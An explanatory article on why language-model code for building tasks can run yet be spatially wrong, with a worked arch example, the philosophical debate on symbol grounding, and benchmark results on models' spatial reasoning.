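# Grounding language-model plans in physical and simulated environments: valid code and spatial correctness

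## What it means for a plan to be valid but spatially wrong

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write programs that build things, such as a house of blocks in a video game, a bracket in engineering software, or a stack of bricks laid by a robot arm. Such a program can be valid code but spatially wrong. For example, it might run without an error but leave a gap in a wall. Researchers discuss this as a problem of grounding, the connection between symbols (here the words and numbers in the program) and the things, positions or effects they stand for.

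### From text to a changed world

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short string of characters, often a word, part of a word or a digit. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling program then picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model may well compute positions along the way, but no step in this loop compares the text with an object.

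The text turns into action when another program reads it. For code, that program is an interpreter, which runs the statements one after another. Statements that affect the world call an API (application programming interface), the functions that a piece of software offers to other programs, such as "place a block here" or "rotate this part". A simulator behind the API holds the world state, a full record of what is where at a given moment, and computes how each action changes it.

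*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a kitchen simulator whose world state is a dictionary that links each object to its properties, condition and location. For example, a chicken breast is cuttable and grabbable, raw and whole, and in the fridge. Every action has preconditions and effects. Grabbing requires empty hands and a grabbable object, and afterwards the agent holds the object. The simulator goes through a plan line by line, checks the preconditions against the current state and updates the state with the action's effects.

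In the building environment of *LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one dictionary lists every placed part with its position and rotation, the joints between parts and the order of assembly. The positions have meaning only relative to a reference frame, which is an origin and a set of axes. In LMBuild, the z axis points up and the ground is at z = 0. In Minecraft and many other games, the y axis points up, so coordinates for an upright arch in one convention produce an arch lying flat on the floor in the other.

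*VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) describes how a model's code is generated, run and judged in a world of voxels, the cells of a three-dimensional grid. The model receives a request in plain English, the documentation of an API with 47 functions, and two or three short examples, and it returns Python code. The platform checks the syntax, clears the scene, runs the code for at most 60 seconds, logs any errors and renders the result from four viewpoints. People then judge the images, though a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) can do this instead.

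The world state stays inside the simulator, so the model has only its own text to work from unless someone sends back a picture or description of that state.

### Five checks and the programs that run them

*Syntactic validity* means that the output parses as code, or as a plan in the required format. A parser can check this from the text alone. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026), language models describe mechanical parts in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a short program checks that the required fields are present and that the dimensions are numbers. A plate 40 mm wide passes that check even if the customer wanted 400 mm.

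*Executability* means that the code or plan runs to the end in the environment without an error. The interpreter and the API together determine whether it does. Nearly 40% of the errors that Zheng and Bordes logged came from invalid API calls, many of them to plausibly named functions that do not exist in the API.

*Physical validity* means that the result obeys the environment's rules, so that no parts overlap, all parts are connected, and all loads are supported. A program that tests this has to read the world state and do geometric or mechanical calculations. To find overlaps, it can divide each part into small cells and look for cells that two parts both occupy. To check loads, *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025), which introduces the brick-building model BrickGPT, uses a solver that looks for a set of forces under which every brick stays at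 rest. In the more flexible *PhysCodeGym* (2026), an AI agent writes small measuring programs for each scene and runs them in Blender, a 3D modelling package, to record contact, support and motion over time.

*Spatial correctness* means that the parts have the positions, sizes, orientations and relations that the specification requires. If the specification fixes every cell, a program can check the result cell by cell. Most requests are looser, such as "build a medieval castle", so a person or a vision-language model has to judge the renders.

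*Functional success* means that the finished object does its job, which is tested by using it. *BuildArena* (2025) does this in simulation, with vehicles that must carry a payload and bridges that must support one.

Syntactic validity and executability are easy to test because existing programming tools give a yes-or-no result without reference to the request. The same interpreter can check code for a castle or a bracket. The other three checks require measurements of a physical or simulated environment. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that uses both kinds of check. A format check rejects malformed commands before they reach the arm, while the collision check depends on a model of the scene that the system must first construct from camera and depth data.

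Unlike an execution error, a misplaced part produces no error message. Lu and colleagues call mistakes that never stop a plan latent failures. In their example, every step executes when a cook slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board.

Spatial mistakes can be hard to find by reading code alone. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a test of how well models edit Blender programs, had five models judge whether edits met their instructions, once from renders and once from the programs. The models' agreement with a human annotator was 4.2 to 9.5 percentage points lower when they saw only the programs. In one case, the edit was supposed to tilt a rail backward. The added rotation looked right, but it combined with a later transformation in the same program and the rail tilted forward.

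Models now rarely produce invalid code for simple single parts. In *P3D-Bench* (2026), ten general-purpose models working from text averaged 0.425% invalid outputs, meaning outputs that a program could not parse, run, validate or export. Valid code is often still incorrect. Across the 17 models in *3DCodeEdit*, 87.0% of edits ran, but 37.1% met every requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 99.3% and 69.9% in October 2026. Some of the requirements concern style, so the gap between the two rates is not purely spatial.

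The problem also occurs outside building tasks. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) examined input files that models wrote for physics simulations. Among the files that ran, and so passed an execution check, between 41% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 60% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) were confirmed to differ from the requested problem, most often in a coefficient or boundary condition.

### An arch that is one cell short

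This example uses a two-dimensional world with x across and y up. Each cell is one unit wide and centred on whole-number coordinates, so the cell at x = 0 reaches from −0.5 to 0.5. The task is to build an arch with pillars three cells high at x = 0 and x = 4 and a one-piece beam across the top at y = 3. A model writes the program below, in which `place` adds a single block and `place_piece` adds several cells as one rigid part.

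```python
for y in range(0, 3):
    place(0, y)
    place(4, y)
place_piece([(x, 3) for x in range(0, 4)])
```

Python's `range` stops before its second number, as Stanford's *Python range() Function* explains. So `range(0, 3)` gives the heights 0, 1 and 2, which is right for the pillars, but `range(0, 4)` gives x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which leaves the beam one cell short of the second pillar. The call should have been `range(0, 5)`. The mistake is easy to make because the pillars stand four units apart, but a beam that covers both takes five cells.

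```
       requested        built
y=3    # # # # #        # # # # .
y=2    # . . . #        # . . . #
y=1    # . . . #        # . . . #
y=0    # . . . #        # . . . #
   x=  0 1 2 3 4        0 1 2 3 4
```

The program parses and runs to the last line, and the simulator adds six pillar blocks and a four-cell beam to the world state. No two parts occupy the same cell, so the log shows no error.

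In a voxel world without gravity, the beam stays where the program put it. Ten of the eleven requested cells are in place, and in a render the end of the beam meets the corner of the second pillar, so someone glancing at the picture might well accept it as correct.

Under gravity the beam tips. *ScaffoldM3C* (Sznaier Camps, He et al., 2026) gives a support rule that explains exactly why. A block is stable if it rests on the ground, or if the point directly below its centre of mass lies within the convex hull of the contact faces underneath it. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all those faces; in two dimensions it is the stretch from the leftmost point of contact to the rightmost. The beam's cells sit at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its centre of mass is at x = 1.5. Its only support is the pillar at x = 0, where the contact runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the centre of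 mass is one unit outside the hull.

The torques about the pillar's inner edge, at x = 0.5, also show that the beam tips. The three overhanging cells have their centres 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 units beyond the edge, so their torques add up to 4.5, where 1 is the torque from one cell's weight at a distance of one unit. The one cell above the pillar counters with only 0.5. With `range(0, 5)`, the centre of mass moves to x = 2, the contacts run from −0.5 to 4.5, and the beam stays up.

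The second pillar does not support the short beam. It begins at x = 3.5, exactly where the beam ends, so the two share an edge but no area, and in a real build the slightest clearance would separate them. Depending on its contact tolerance, a physics engine working with perfect coordinates might still treat the shared edge as support and record the beam as standing, so whether a structure falls depends partly on the simulator.

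A block can overhang its base and still be stable if its centre of mass stays above the base, and *Stack It Up!* (2025) includes such a block among its ten stable patterns. Weight on top can also keep an overhanging beam from tipping. Each extra block on the left end of the short beam adds 0.5 to the side that holds it back, so nine of them would outweigh the overhang. The support rule tests each block as it is placed, so it would reject the beam before the nine could be added. The BrickGPT work faces the same difficulty. Many structures are unstable when half built but stable when complete, so a stability test after every brick could rule out too many good designs.

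Finally, suppose a cart three cells wide and three cells high must pass through the arch. The program's results then depend on the world as follows.

| Check | Without gravity | With gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic validity | pass | pass |
| Executability | pass | pass |
| Physical validity | pass | fail |
| Spatial correctness | fail | fail |
| Functional success (the cart gets through) | pass | fail |

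### A structure can stand and still be the wrong one

Code that does not parse cannot run, but otherwise a plan can fail one check and still pass a later one. Without gravity, the faulty arch works even with a cell missing. Under gravity, a second mistake can compensate for the first. If the program also puts the right-hand pillar at x = 3, the short beam covers both pillars. Its contacts then run from −0.5 to 3.5, and the centre of mass at 1.5 is inside that range, so the arch stands. But the arch is one cell narrower than requested, and the cart no longer fits.

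BrickGPT also does better at physical validity than at matching a target. On LMBuild's scales of 0 to 100, it scored 100 for avoiding collisions and 84.5 for stability, but 32.1 for resemblance to the reference object. The comparison is a little unfair to BrickGPT, which builds only with toy bricks, while LMBuild's targets include robots and workshop machines. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a model trained to imitate stable examples. Its outputs roughly filled the target shape, but their bricks overlapped or barely held together.

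Physical validity involves several requirements, and a repair can satisfy one but miss another. When *ReWorldBench* (2026) gave models faulty 3D scenes to fix, some restored the support under a floating chair but left another pair of objects passing through each other.

A repair can also drop a requirement that no physical check covers. In an example from *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), the request was for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. After the control software reported a collision, the language model rewrote the plan so that one truck went after the other. The new plan was safe and ran, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the trucks no longer drove in parallel. The control software had reported success and gave the model no sign that a requirement was missing.

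## What grounding means, and whether a model trained on text can have it

Some critics of language models would expect mistakes like these, because a system that learns only from text has never had contact with the trucks and beams it writes about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this argument in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

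Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own. Usually people supply the meaning when they read the output, which makes it, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Harnad drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese carries on a written conversation in Chinese by following a rule book.

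Harnad's example is a learner who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines characters using other characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, describes this as an infinite regress. To stop it, the learner needs to connect some words to their meanings without using definitions, and can then learn the rest from definitions. That connection almost certainly comes from the ability to pick out the things those first words refer to by sensing and handling them.

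Harnad therefore proposed grounding symbols in two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and categorical representations keep the stable features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. He thought neural networks might learn both.

Some twenty years earlier, Terry Winograd at MIT had written SHRDLU, a program that connected words to a simulated world. Built between 1968 and 1970, it held typed conversations about a box of blocks. The user could name groups of blocks, ask what was where, or tell the program to move a block. Winograd hand-wrote the procedures that tied words to this world. A colour word made the program check a property in its record of the blocks, and "pick up" made it move a simulated hand. When the user asked for a stack of two pyramids, the program replied that it could not build one. Words with no procedure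 had no connection to anything, so the method never spread far beyond the simulated blocks.

Harnad could still object that SHRDLU's blocks were only records in a computer, which people read as blocks. That objection matters less for a building task, because the words only have to match the simulator's world state. Programmers of today's building simulators do only half of what Winograd did. They connect a call such as `place(4, 0)` by hand to one cell of the world state, but nobody connects the word "arch" to an arrangement of cells. The model has to turn the request into the numbers for each call using what it learned in training, and the dispute is over whether text can teach it enough to do so.

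### The octopus and the orange

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from form, the visible marks of language, cannot in principle learn meaning, no matter how much text it is given. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer each castaway in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when one castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, Bender and Koller expected it to fail because it has never perceived the objects involved.

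That prediction now looks wrong, at least for the text of the answer. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that language models often give plausible replies to this sort of question. Their version of the story leaves out the octopus's failure. Even if the castaways never notice the switch, the octopus's messages intuitively have no meaning of their own. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also removes the part that an experiment could check. To find out whether a catapult described in a plausible reply would throw a coconut, someone has to build it, in the world or in a simulator.

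Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) made a broader criticism in *Experience Grounds Language*. They began with a remark common in language-processing courses, that nobody can learn a language from the radio, and compared training on internet text to trying to learn one that way. They proposed five "world scopes", each giving a learner access to more of the world than the last. The first four appear below with their question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana.

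| World scope | What the learner has | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | Curated collections of text | Both are nouns for things that people can hold |
| 2. Internet | Text on the scale of the web | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Images, sound and touch as well | How easily each one deforms, though probably not the force this takes |
| 4. Embodiment | Actions and their results | Oranges and baseballs handle alike because of their texture and weight, while oranges and bananas both have a peel and are edible |

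The fifth scope is the social world. For construction, the step from the third scope to the fourth is the most interesting. Bisk and colleagues expected a learner with good perception to be able to judge whether a car would fit through a tunnel, but to struggle with whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown either. They also mentioned that children learn what an action requires and causes by trial and error, such as when stacking blocks, where the environment supplies unlimited correction.

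Individual questions like these are now poor tests, because any current chatbot can say something sensible about plates and frisbees, and people have discussed such examples online. Bisk and colleagues also thought in 2020 that text training was approaching diminishing returns. On one test of word prediction, a model with about ten times the parameters had gained 8 percentage points and still left a quarter of the items unsolved. Models have improved enormously since, so their forecast was wrong. But developers added images and human feedback along the way, so the improvement doesn't show how far text alone would have got. Research was slower to move towards action. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021), a review of the previous decade's work, found growing attention to the third scope and no clear growth in the fourth.

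### Meaning from the relations between words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that Bender and Koller had assumed, without demonstrating it, that reference is the key to meaning. Words such as "justice" have no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular object. A country could issue stamps that were made of glass, too small to see, or only online, and people would recognise them as stamps because of their connection with payment, letters and delivery. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts.

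Text could plausibly teach such relations, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out gravity from the movement of the moon. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a dynamical system with many dimensions from a record of one dimension. If text is a partial record of human thought, a model may be able to recover some of the structure behind it.

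They concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like. They still treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others, and they allow that experience of acting in an environment like ours may lead to the richest understanding. Reference is hard to do without for words about building. A model might know that "left" is the opposite of "right" and that a beam rests on pillars, but those relations alone do not determine which way is up in a given simulator. If a program uses the wrong vertical axis, an arch can lie flat on the floor with every relation between its parts intact.

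*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a different reply by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model that learns from that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way. If so, a model can refer to the Colosseum, but that doesn't mean it knows how the arches are arranged.

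### Teaching GPT-3 which way is left

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried to measure how much grounding a text-trained model still needs. If the model has already learned from text how "north", "east", "south" and "west" relate to one another, a few examples of north and east should be enough for it to work out south and west, just as a hiker who learns which way is north also knows where south is.

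Patel and Pavlick tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion. The models were text-only, so each spatial world was written as a grid of up to eight rows and eight columns, filled with 0s except for a single 1. The model had to name the 1's position, using either six spatial terms (left, right, up, down, top and bottom) or the eight compass directions. In a three-by-three grid, for example, a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". For colours, the model was given the three numbers that define a colour on a screen and had to name it, from a set of 367. Patel and Pavlick put worked examples in the prompt and did not change the models' weights.

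Web pages contain plenty of colour tables and labelled grids, so a model could succeed from memory. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also used rotated worlds, where "north" might mean east but the directions kept their relations to one another. In random worlds, they scrambled the labels, which destroyed these relations. A model that relies on relations should do equally well in the true and rotated worlds and badly in the random ones.

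GPT-3 did roughly that. The table gives the share of cases in which its most probable answer was right.

| What GPT-3 had to name | True world | Rotated | Random | Guessing within the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms from the examples, in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass directions from the examples, in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Spatial terms missing from the examples | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
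| Compass directions missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours from a part of the colour range missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The GPT-2 models scored close to chance on the directions and spatial terms. GPT-3's wrong answers were also sensible. It answered with a word from the right set 98% of the time, against 53% for the smallest model, and its wrong colours tended to be near the right ones.

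These results support Piantadosi and Hill's view that text teaches the structure and a few examples can attach it to a world, but the effect is modest. With held-out spatial terms, GPT-3 was right a little over a quarter of the time, compared with a sixth for random guessing. Patel and Pavlick report that a correct answer was among its top three in 64% of those cases, but three different random guesses from six words would include a correct one half the time. The colour scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", which may explain why accuracy was 11% even with scrambled colours.

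The experiment also tested the reverse of what building requires, since the model was given a position and produced a word, while a builder has to turn a word into positions. A 1 in the fourth of five columns counted as "right", so the task would not have detected a one-cell error like the one that brought down the arch.

Before the colour result, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that text-trained models represent colour words in an arrangement that mirrors how people perceive colours. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) examined whether language models could learn such perceptual spaces more generally, and described the evidence as promising, at least for colour. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) replaced the grids with a continuous simulated world and a stacking task. It recorded how objects behaved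 in the simulation and used a simple geometric mapping to connect those records to the words' vectors. It found that an object's behaviour carries information about its properties, so learning "sphere" can help to ground "round".

The newest result is less encouraging about text as a format. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning with *MentalMap*, a benchmark of simulated rooms described in eight languages. Scores drop sharply in all eight, so the paper attributes the drop to the use of text alone. Other researchers have looked for spatial variables in language models' internal activations.

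### Which kind of grounding counts

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding." Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, and the word "beam" can illustrate them.

- Referential grounding connects "beam" to actual beams.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to what beams look like and how they feel to lift.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pillar" and "load".
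- Communicative grounding is what two builders do when they make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to an entry in a knowledge base.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect representations to one another without explaining how any of them refers to the world. They make the same objection to Harnad's own solution, since an image of a beam is also a representation, and something still has to connect it to beams.

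On their account, an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain, and was selected for carrying that information. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it. This history of selection also makes error possible, since a state whose function is to track something can do so badly.

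The information condition is easier to meet, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. Most people know of enriched uranium in the same indirect way. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the later stage of training, in which human judges prefer some answers to others. When the judges prefer factually accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right, and what counts as right depends on the world.

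More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can be enough in areas with strict rules. Their evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they flipped a piece in that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. A voxel world also has strict rules, but a general-purpose model has presumably seen far fewer complete records of block placements than Othello-GPT saw of Othello games.

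On this account neither cameras nor bodies are necessary or sufficient for reference. If engineers attach a finished language model to a robot and never train it on whether the robot succeeds, its words refer no more than they did before. In a 2026 Brains Blog post revisiting the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer robot models whose training depends on successful action. They also suggest that whatever such systems represent may not match human concepts.

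Several philosophers object to the account. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Grindrod finds it odd for a relatively minor stage of training to determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, when that stage is not what makes the models impressive. They answer that an output's quality is separate from whether it has a meaning of its own. A commenter on the blog post compared the models to a thermometer, which correlates with temperature but understands nothing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that words get their meanings from speakers' intentions, and that models have none.

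Researchers have not settled whether a model trained only on text can have grounding. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the participating language-processing researchers agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

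### Reference, perception and correction

The debate about grounding conflates three questions that have separate answers for someone who wants a model to build an arch. The first is whether the model's words refer to things, for example whether "pillar" in its output is about pillars. The second is whether the model perceives anything, such as a photograph of the site or a render of what it has built. The third is whether anything corrects the model's output based on its effect.

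A vision-language model that writes code for an arch from a photograph in a single attempt has perception but no correction, because it gets no feedback on what the code built. A text-only model can be corrected by the message "block 7 has no support" even though it has no perception of the structure. A model could also refer to pillars, in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, without a picture or feedback.

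Correction during training changes the model, while correction during use changes only the current plan. Both kinds require a standard. Schlangen (2022) argues in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* that language is grounded in public standards for doing things right, which a community upholds and debates, and that adding images does not supply those standards. For code, the interpreter enforces such standards, but the standards for an arch come from the customer's specification.

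### What each position predicts about the faulty arch

Bender and Koller's position is consistent with models writing code that runs but builds the wrong thing. Syntax is form, which a model can learn from text, but where a block ends up lies outside the text. In the 3DCodeEdit test, more edits ran than met every requirement, which seems to be what they would expect. This gap is weak evidence for their position, because meeting every requirement is harder than writing code that runs, and a fully grounded human programmer would also score lower on it. The best model succeeded on most of the edits, which would be difficult to explain if it had no access to meaning, though it may have gained some from sources other than text. A single error is also weak evidence that a model lacks grounding, since a programmer who has built real arches can still write `range(0, 4)` for a beam that needs five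 cells.

Piantadosi and Hill's position implies a more specific prediction. If a model has the relations but lacks the anchor, its structures should be coherent but wrongly placed, for instance mirrored or lying on their side, and a sentence about the axes or a couple of examples should correct them. An experimenter can test this by changing the axes and seeing which errors disappear when the prompt explains the new axes. Miscounted cells should remain, which would mean that they have another cause.

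If Bisk and colleagues are right, a model's errors should depend on the kind of experience a task requires. Pictures should help it judge whether the cart fits through the arch, and trying things out should help it judge whether the beam tips. Both predictions can be tested by giving one model the same tasks with and without renders, and with and without simulator feedback.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is compatible with any number of faulty arches, because they say explicitly that an inaccurate model can still refer. It does suggest that if a developer rewards a model only for code that runs, training will favour internal states that track what the interpreter accepts, but not states that track where the beam ends. Rewarding the finished structure should change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss building, so this is an extension of their view, and even a large improvement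 in the structures would show only that correction works. A critic who holds that meaning requires intentions could accept the improvement and keep that position, because it makes no prediction about where the blocks go.

Bender and Koller's claim about systems that learn only from text has become difficult to test, because by 2026 most leading models also take images and have been trained extensively on feedback. Researchers therefore can't use these models' scores on building tasks to determine what text alone can teach, but they can measure how much a picture or a correction adds by running the same model with and without it.

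## How a model works out positions, and where it goes wrong

A building program needs numbers, so a language model has to convert words like "left" into coordinates. Suppose that in a block world x runs east, y runs north, and a house has a south-facing door at (5, 0). Someone asks for a torch one block to the left of the door, then asks for the whole house to be rotated a quarter turn clockwise about the origin. The model has to decide whose left the request means, express "one block to the left" as a change in x or y, calculate the positions before and after the rotation, and keep track of where everything is before adding the next part.

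Researchers have mostly tested these steps with written questions that have one right answer. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three kinds of question. The models had to answer with one of four letters in a single pass, so they could not write out any working. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 questions of each kind per language. Guessing would score 25%.

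| Task | Example | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations | B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C, E is right of D. Where is E relative to A? (behind) | 49% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Tracking orientation | You face north, then turn right, left, around and right. Which way do you face? (west) | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| Executing a movement program | Start at (0, 0, 0), move forward 3, right 2, and so on. Where do you end up? | 62% | 52.5% | 57.5% |

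Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the other instruction-trained model, scored between 0% and 4% on everything. Random guessing would do far better, so those scores probably reflect a problem with the answer format.

### Whose left

For someone outside the house looking north at the door, left is west, so the torch goes at (4, 0). For someone standing in the doorway looking out, left is east, so it goes at (6, 0).

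Models do best when a description uses fixed directions such as north and south. In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) had people describe photographs of real rooms using fixed directions, the point of view of an observer or object, or a mixture of the two. All eight models in the main comparison scored higher with fixed directions. On questions about where objects stood, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, got 89% right with fixed directions and 43% right with descriptions from a point of view, although the second figure is based on only 28 questions.

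Jiang and colleagues also describe a recurring error that they call "Bed-North". The models are asked what is on the left of a person lying on their back with their head to the north. The correct answer is east, because someone lying this way has left and right swapped compared with someone standing and facing north. The models tended to answer west. Jiang and colleagues suggest that "left" and "west" often occur together in text, so the models repeat the usual pairing without working out the rotation. In An and colleagues' orientation task, wrong answers similarly leaned towards common directions such as north and east.

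Models still have this difficulty when they are given images. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, a test of vision-language models published in October 2026, the two proprietary models compared did best on directions relative to the world, where Qwen3.7-Plus scored 58.4% and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.9%. They did worse on directions relative to the camera and worst on directions relative to another object.

In three dimensions, a model also has to use the correct direction for the third axis. Many 3D programs find a character's left or right by taking the cross product of two vectors, which gives a third vector at right angles to both. With x to the right and y up, z points towards the viewer in some software (a right-handed system) and away in others (left-handed). The cross product of "forward" and "up" gives the character's right in the first system and its left in the second, and swapping the two vectors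 reverses the answer. In Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a June 2026 benchmark of 80 questions, all sixteen models failed both a question on finding the vector to a character's left and one on finding an angle whose sign shows whether a target is on the left. Snap found that most had taken the cross product in the wrong order. Its scorer also rejected answers that left out a required operation or the final answer line, so some of the failures in this category were not about geometry.

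A test question can contain the same ambiguity. In one of An and colleagues' sample items, a point at (2, 3, 0) is reflected "across the z-axis" and then moved up by 1. Reflecting it across the axis itself and then moving it up gives (−2, −3, 1), which is not among the options. The intended answer, (2, 3, 1), requires reading the phrase as "change the sign of z".

### Adding up relations

Once the frame is fixed, a model can treat each relation as a step and add the steps together. In the first example in the table, E is one step left, two steps back and one step right of A. The left and right steps cancel, so E is directly behind A. An and colleagues found that wrong answers often got one axis right and the other wrong, which in this example would mean answering "left and behind".

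Longer chains of spatial steps are harder for models to follow. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) generated stories by taking a random walk on a grid, describing each step in a sentence, and usually shuffling the sentences. The model then had to pick which of eight directions led from one named point to another.

| Relations to combine | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
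| 2 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 21% | 52% |

GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but its accuracy dropped significantly at 50 relations and was approaching the level of guessing at 100.

McPheat and colleagues then asked models only to translate each story into logical facts, which a separate program combined. With GPT-4o translating, about 90% of the answers to ten-relation stories were right, compared with 21% when GPT-4o also had to combine the relations. At that length, GPT-4o could read the relations well enough but usually failed to combine them correctly. Translation broke down in longer stories, and about 20% of the answers were right at 100 relations.

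The translation errors also resemble the problem with building code. Smaller models more often wrote facts that did not compile, for example by leaving out a full stop, while larger models more often wrote valid facts with the wrong meaning, such as `left(B, A)` for "A is to the left of B".

### Turning the scene

A clockwise quarter turn about the origin sends (x, y) to (y, −x), so the torch moves from (4, 0) to (0, −4) and the door from (5, 0) to (0, −5). The house now faces west, and the torch is still on the left for someone facing the door. A model that uses the anticlockwise formula, (−y, x), puts the torch at (0, 4), eight blocks from the correct position.

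Small models can hardly work out positions in a single pass. An and colleagues' orientation task involves only quarter turns, half turns and four compass directions, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28%, close to chance.

The multilingual test *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (May 2026) arranges its questions in six levels, from single facts about an object to a complete map of the scene. Models could usually report facts stated in the text, but their scores fell sharply at the fourth level, where they had to rotate the scene or describe it from another viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on single facts and about 23% on viewpoint questions. Twelve of the thirteen models scored high enough on single facts for a meaningful comparison, and all twelve scored less than half as well on viewpoint questions in every language.

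The researchers gave the same written questions to at least three native speakers of each of the eight languages. These speakers scored 0% on viewpoint questions in every language, and about 41% on questions about how actions changed the scene. The researchers attribute these results to text overloading working memory, in people as well as in models.

That is a lot to conclude from such a small pilot. The participants could not take notes, and skipped questions counted as wrong. One of the viewpoint tasks only needed a yes or no, so anyone who guessed would have scored above zero. This suggests that many participants gave up on these questions. The result shows that the questions are hard to do in one's head, but people who build things draw sketches, so it doesn't show how well they would do in practice.

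The size of the collapse also depends on the test. In *SpatialText*, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86% on questions about changing perspective, while the 7-to-12-billion-parameter models scored between 31% and 66%. Those models wrote out their reasoning first, and guessing scores about 25% on these questions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Reading grids and counting cells

Even without a rotation, a model may misread starting positions. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on grids made of text characters. When asked which quarter of the grid contained an X, Claude without extended reasoning got 98% right on the five smallest grids and 61% on the five largest, which went up to 300 by 300. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 22%. Every model scored 0% on the largest grids when asked for the coordinates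 of the X after a reflection.

Bai and colleagues also separated errors in reading positions from errors in calculation. In the quarter task, the models' answers usually matched where they thought the X was, so they erred mainly in locating it. In a task about which letter was nearest to the X, about half of the errors were mathematical.

Some of the misreading comes from how software splits text into tokens. In the original grids, each dot and the space after it formed one token, so finding the X meant counting tokens. Removing the spaces let as many as 32 dots merge into one token, and accuracy in the quarter task improved. The same change hurt performance in a word-search task, because the letters merged into meaningless chunks.

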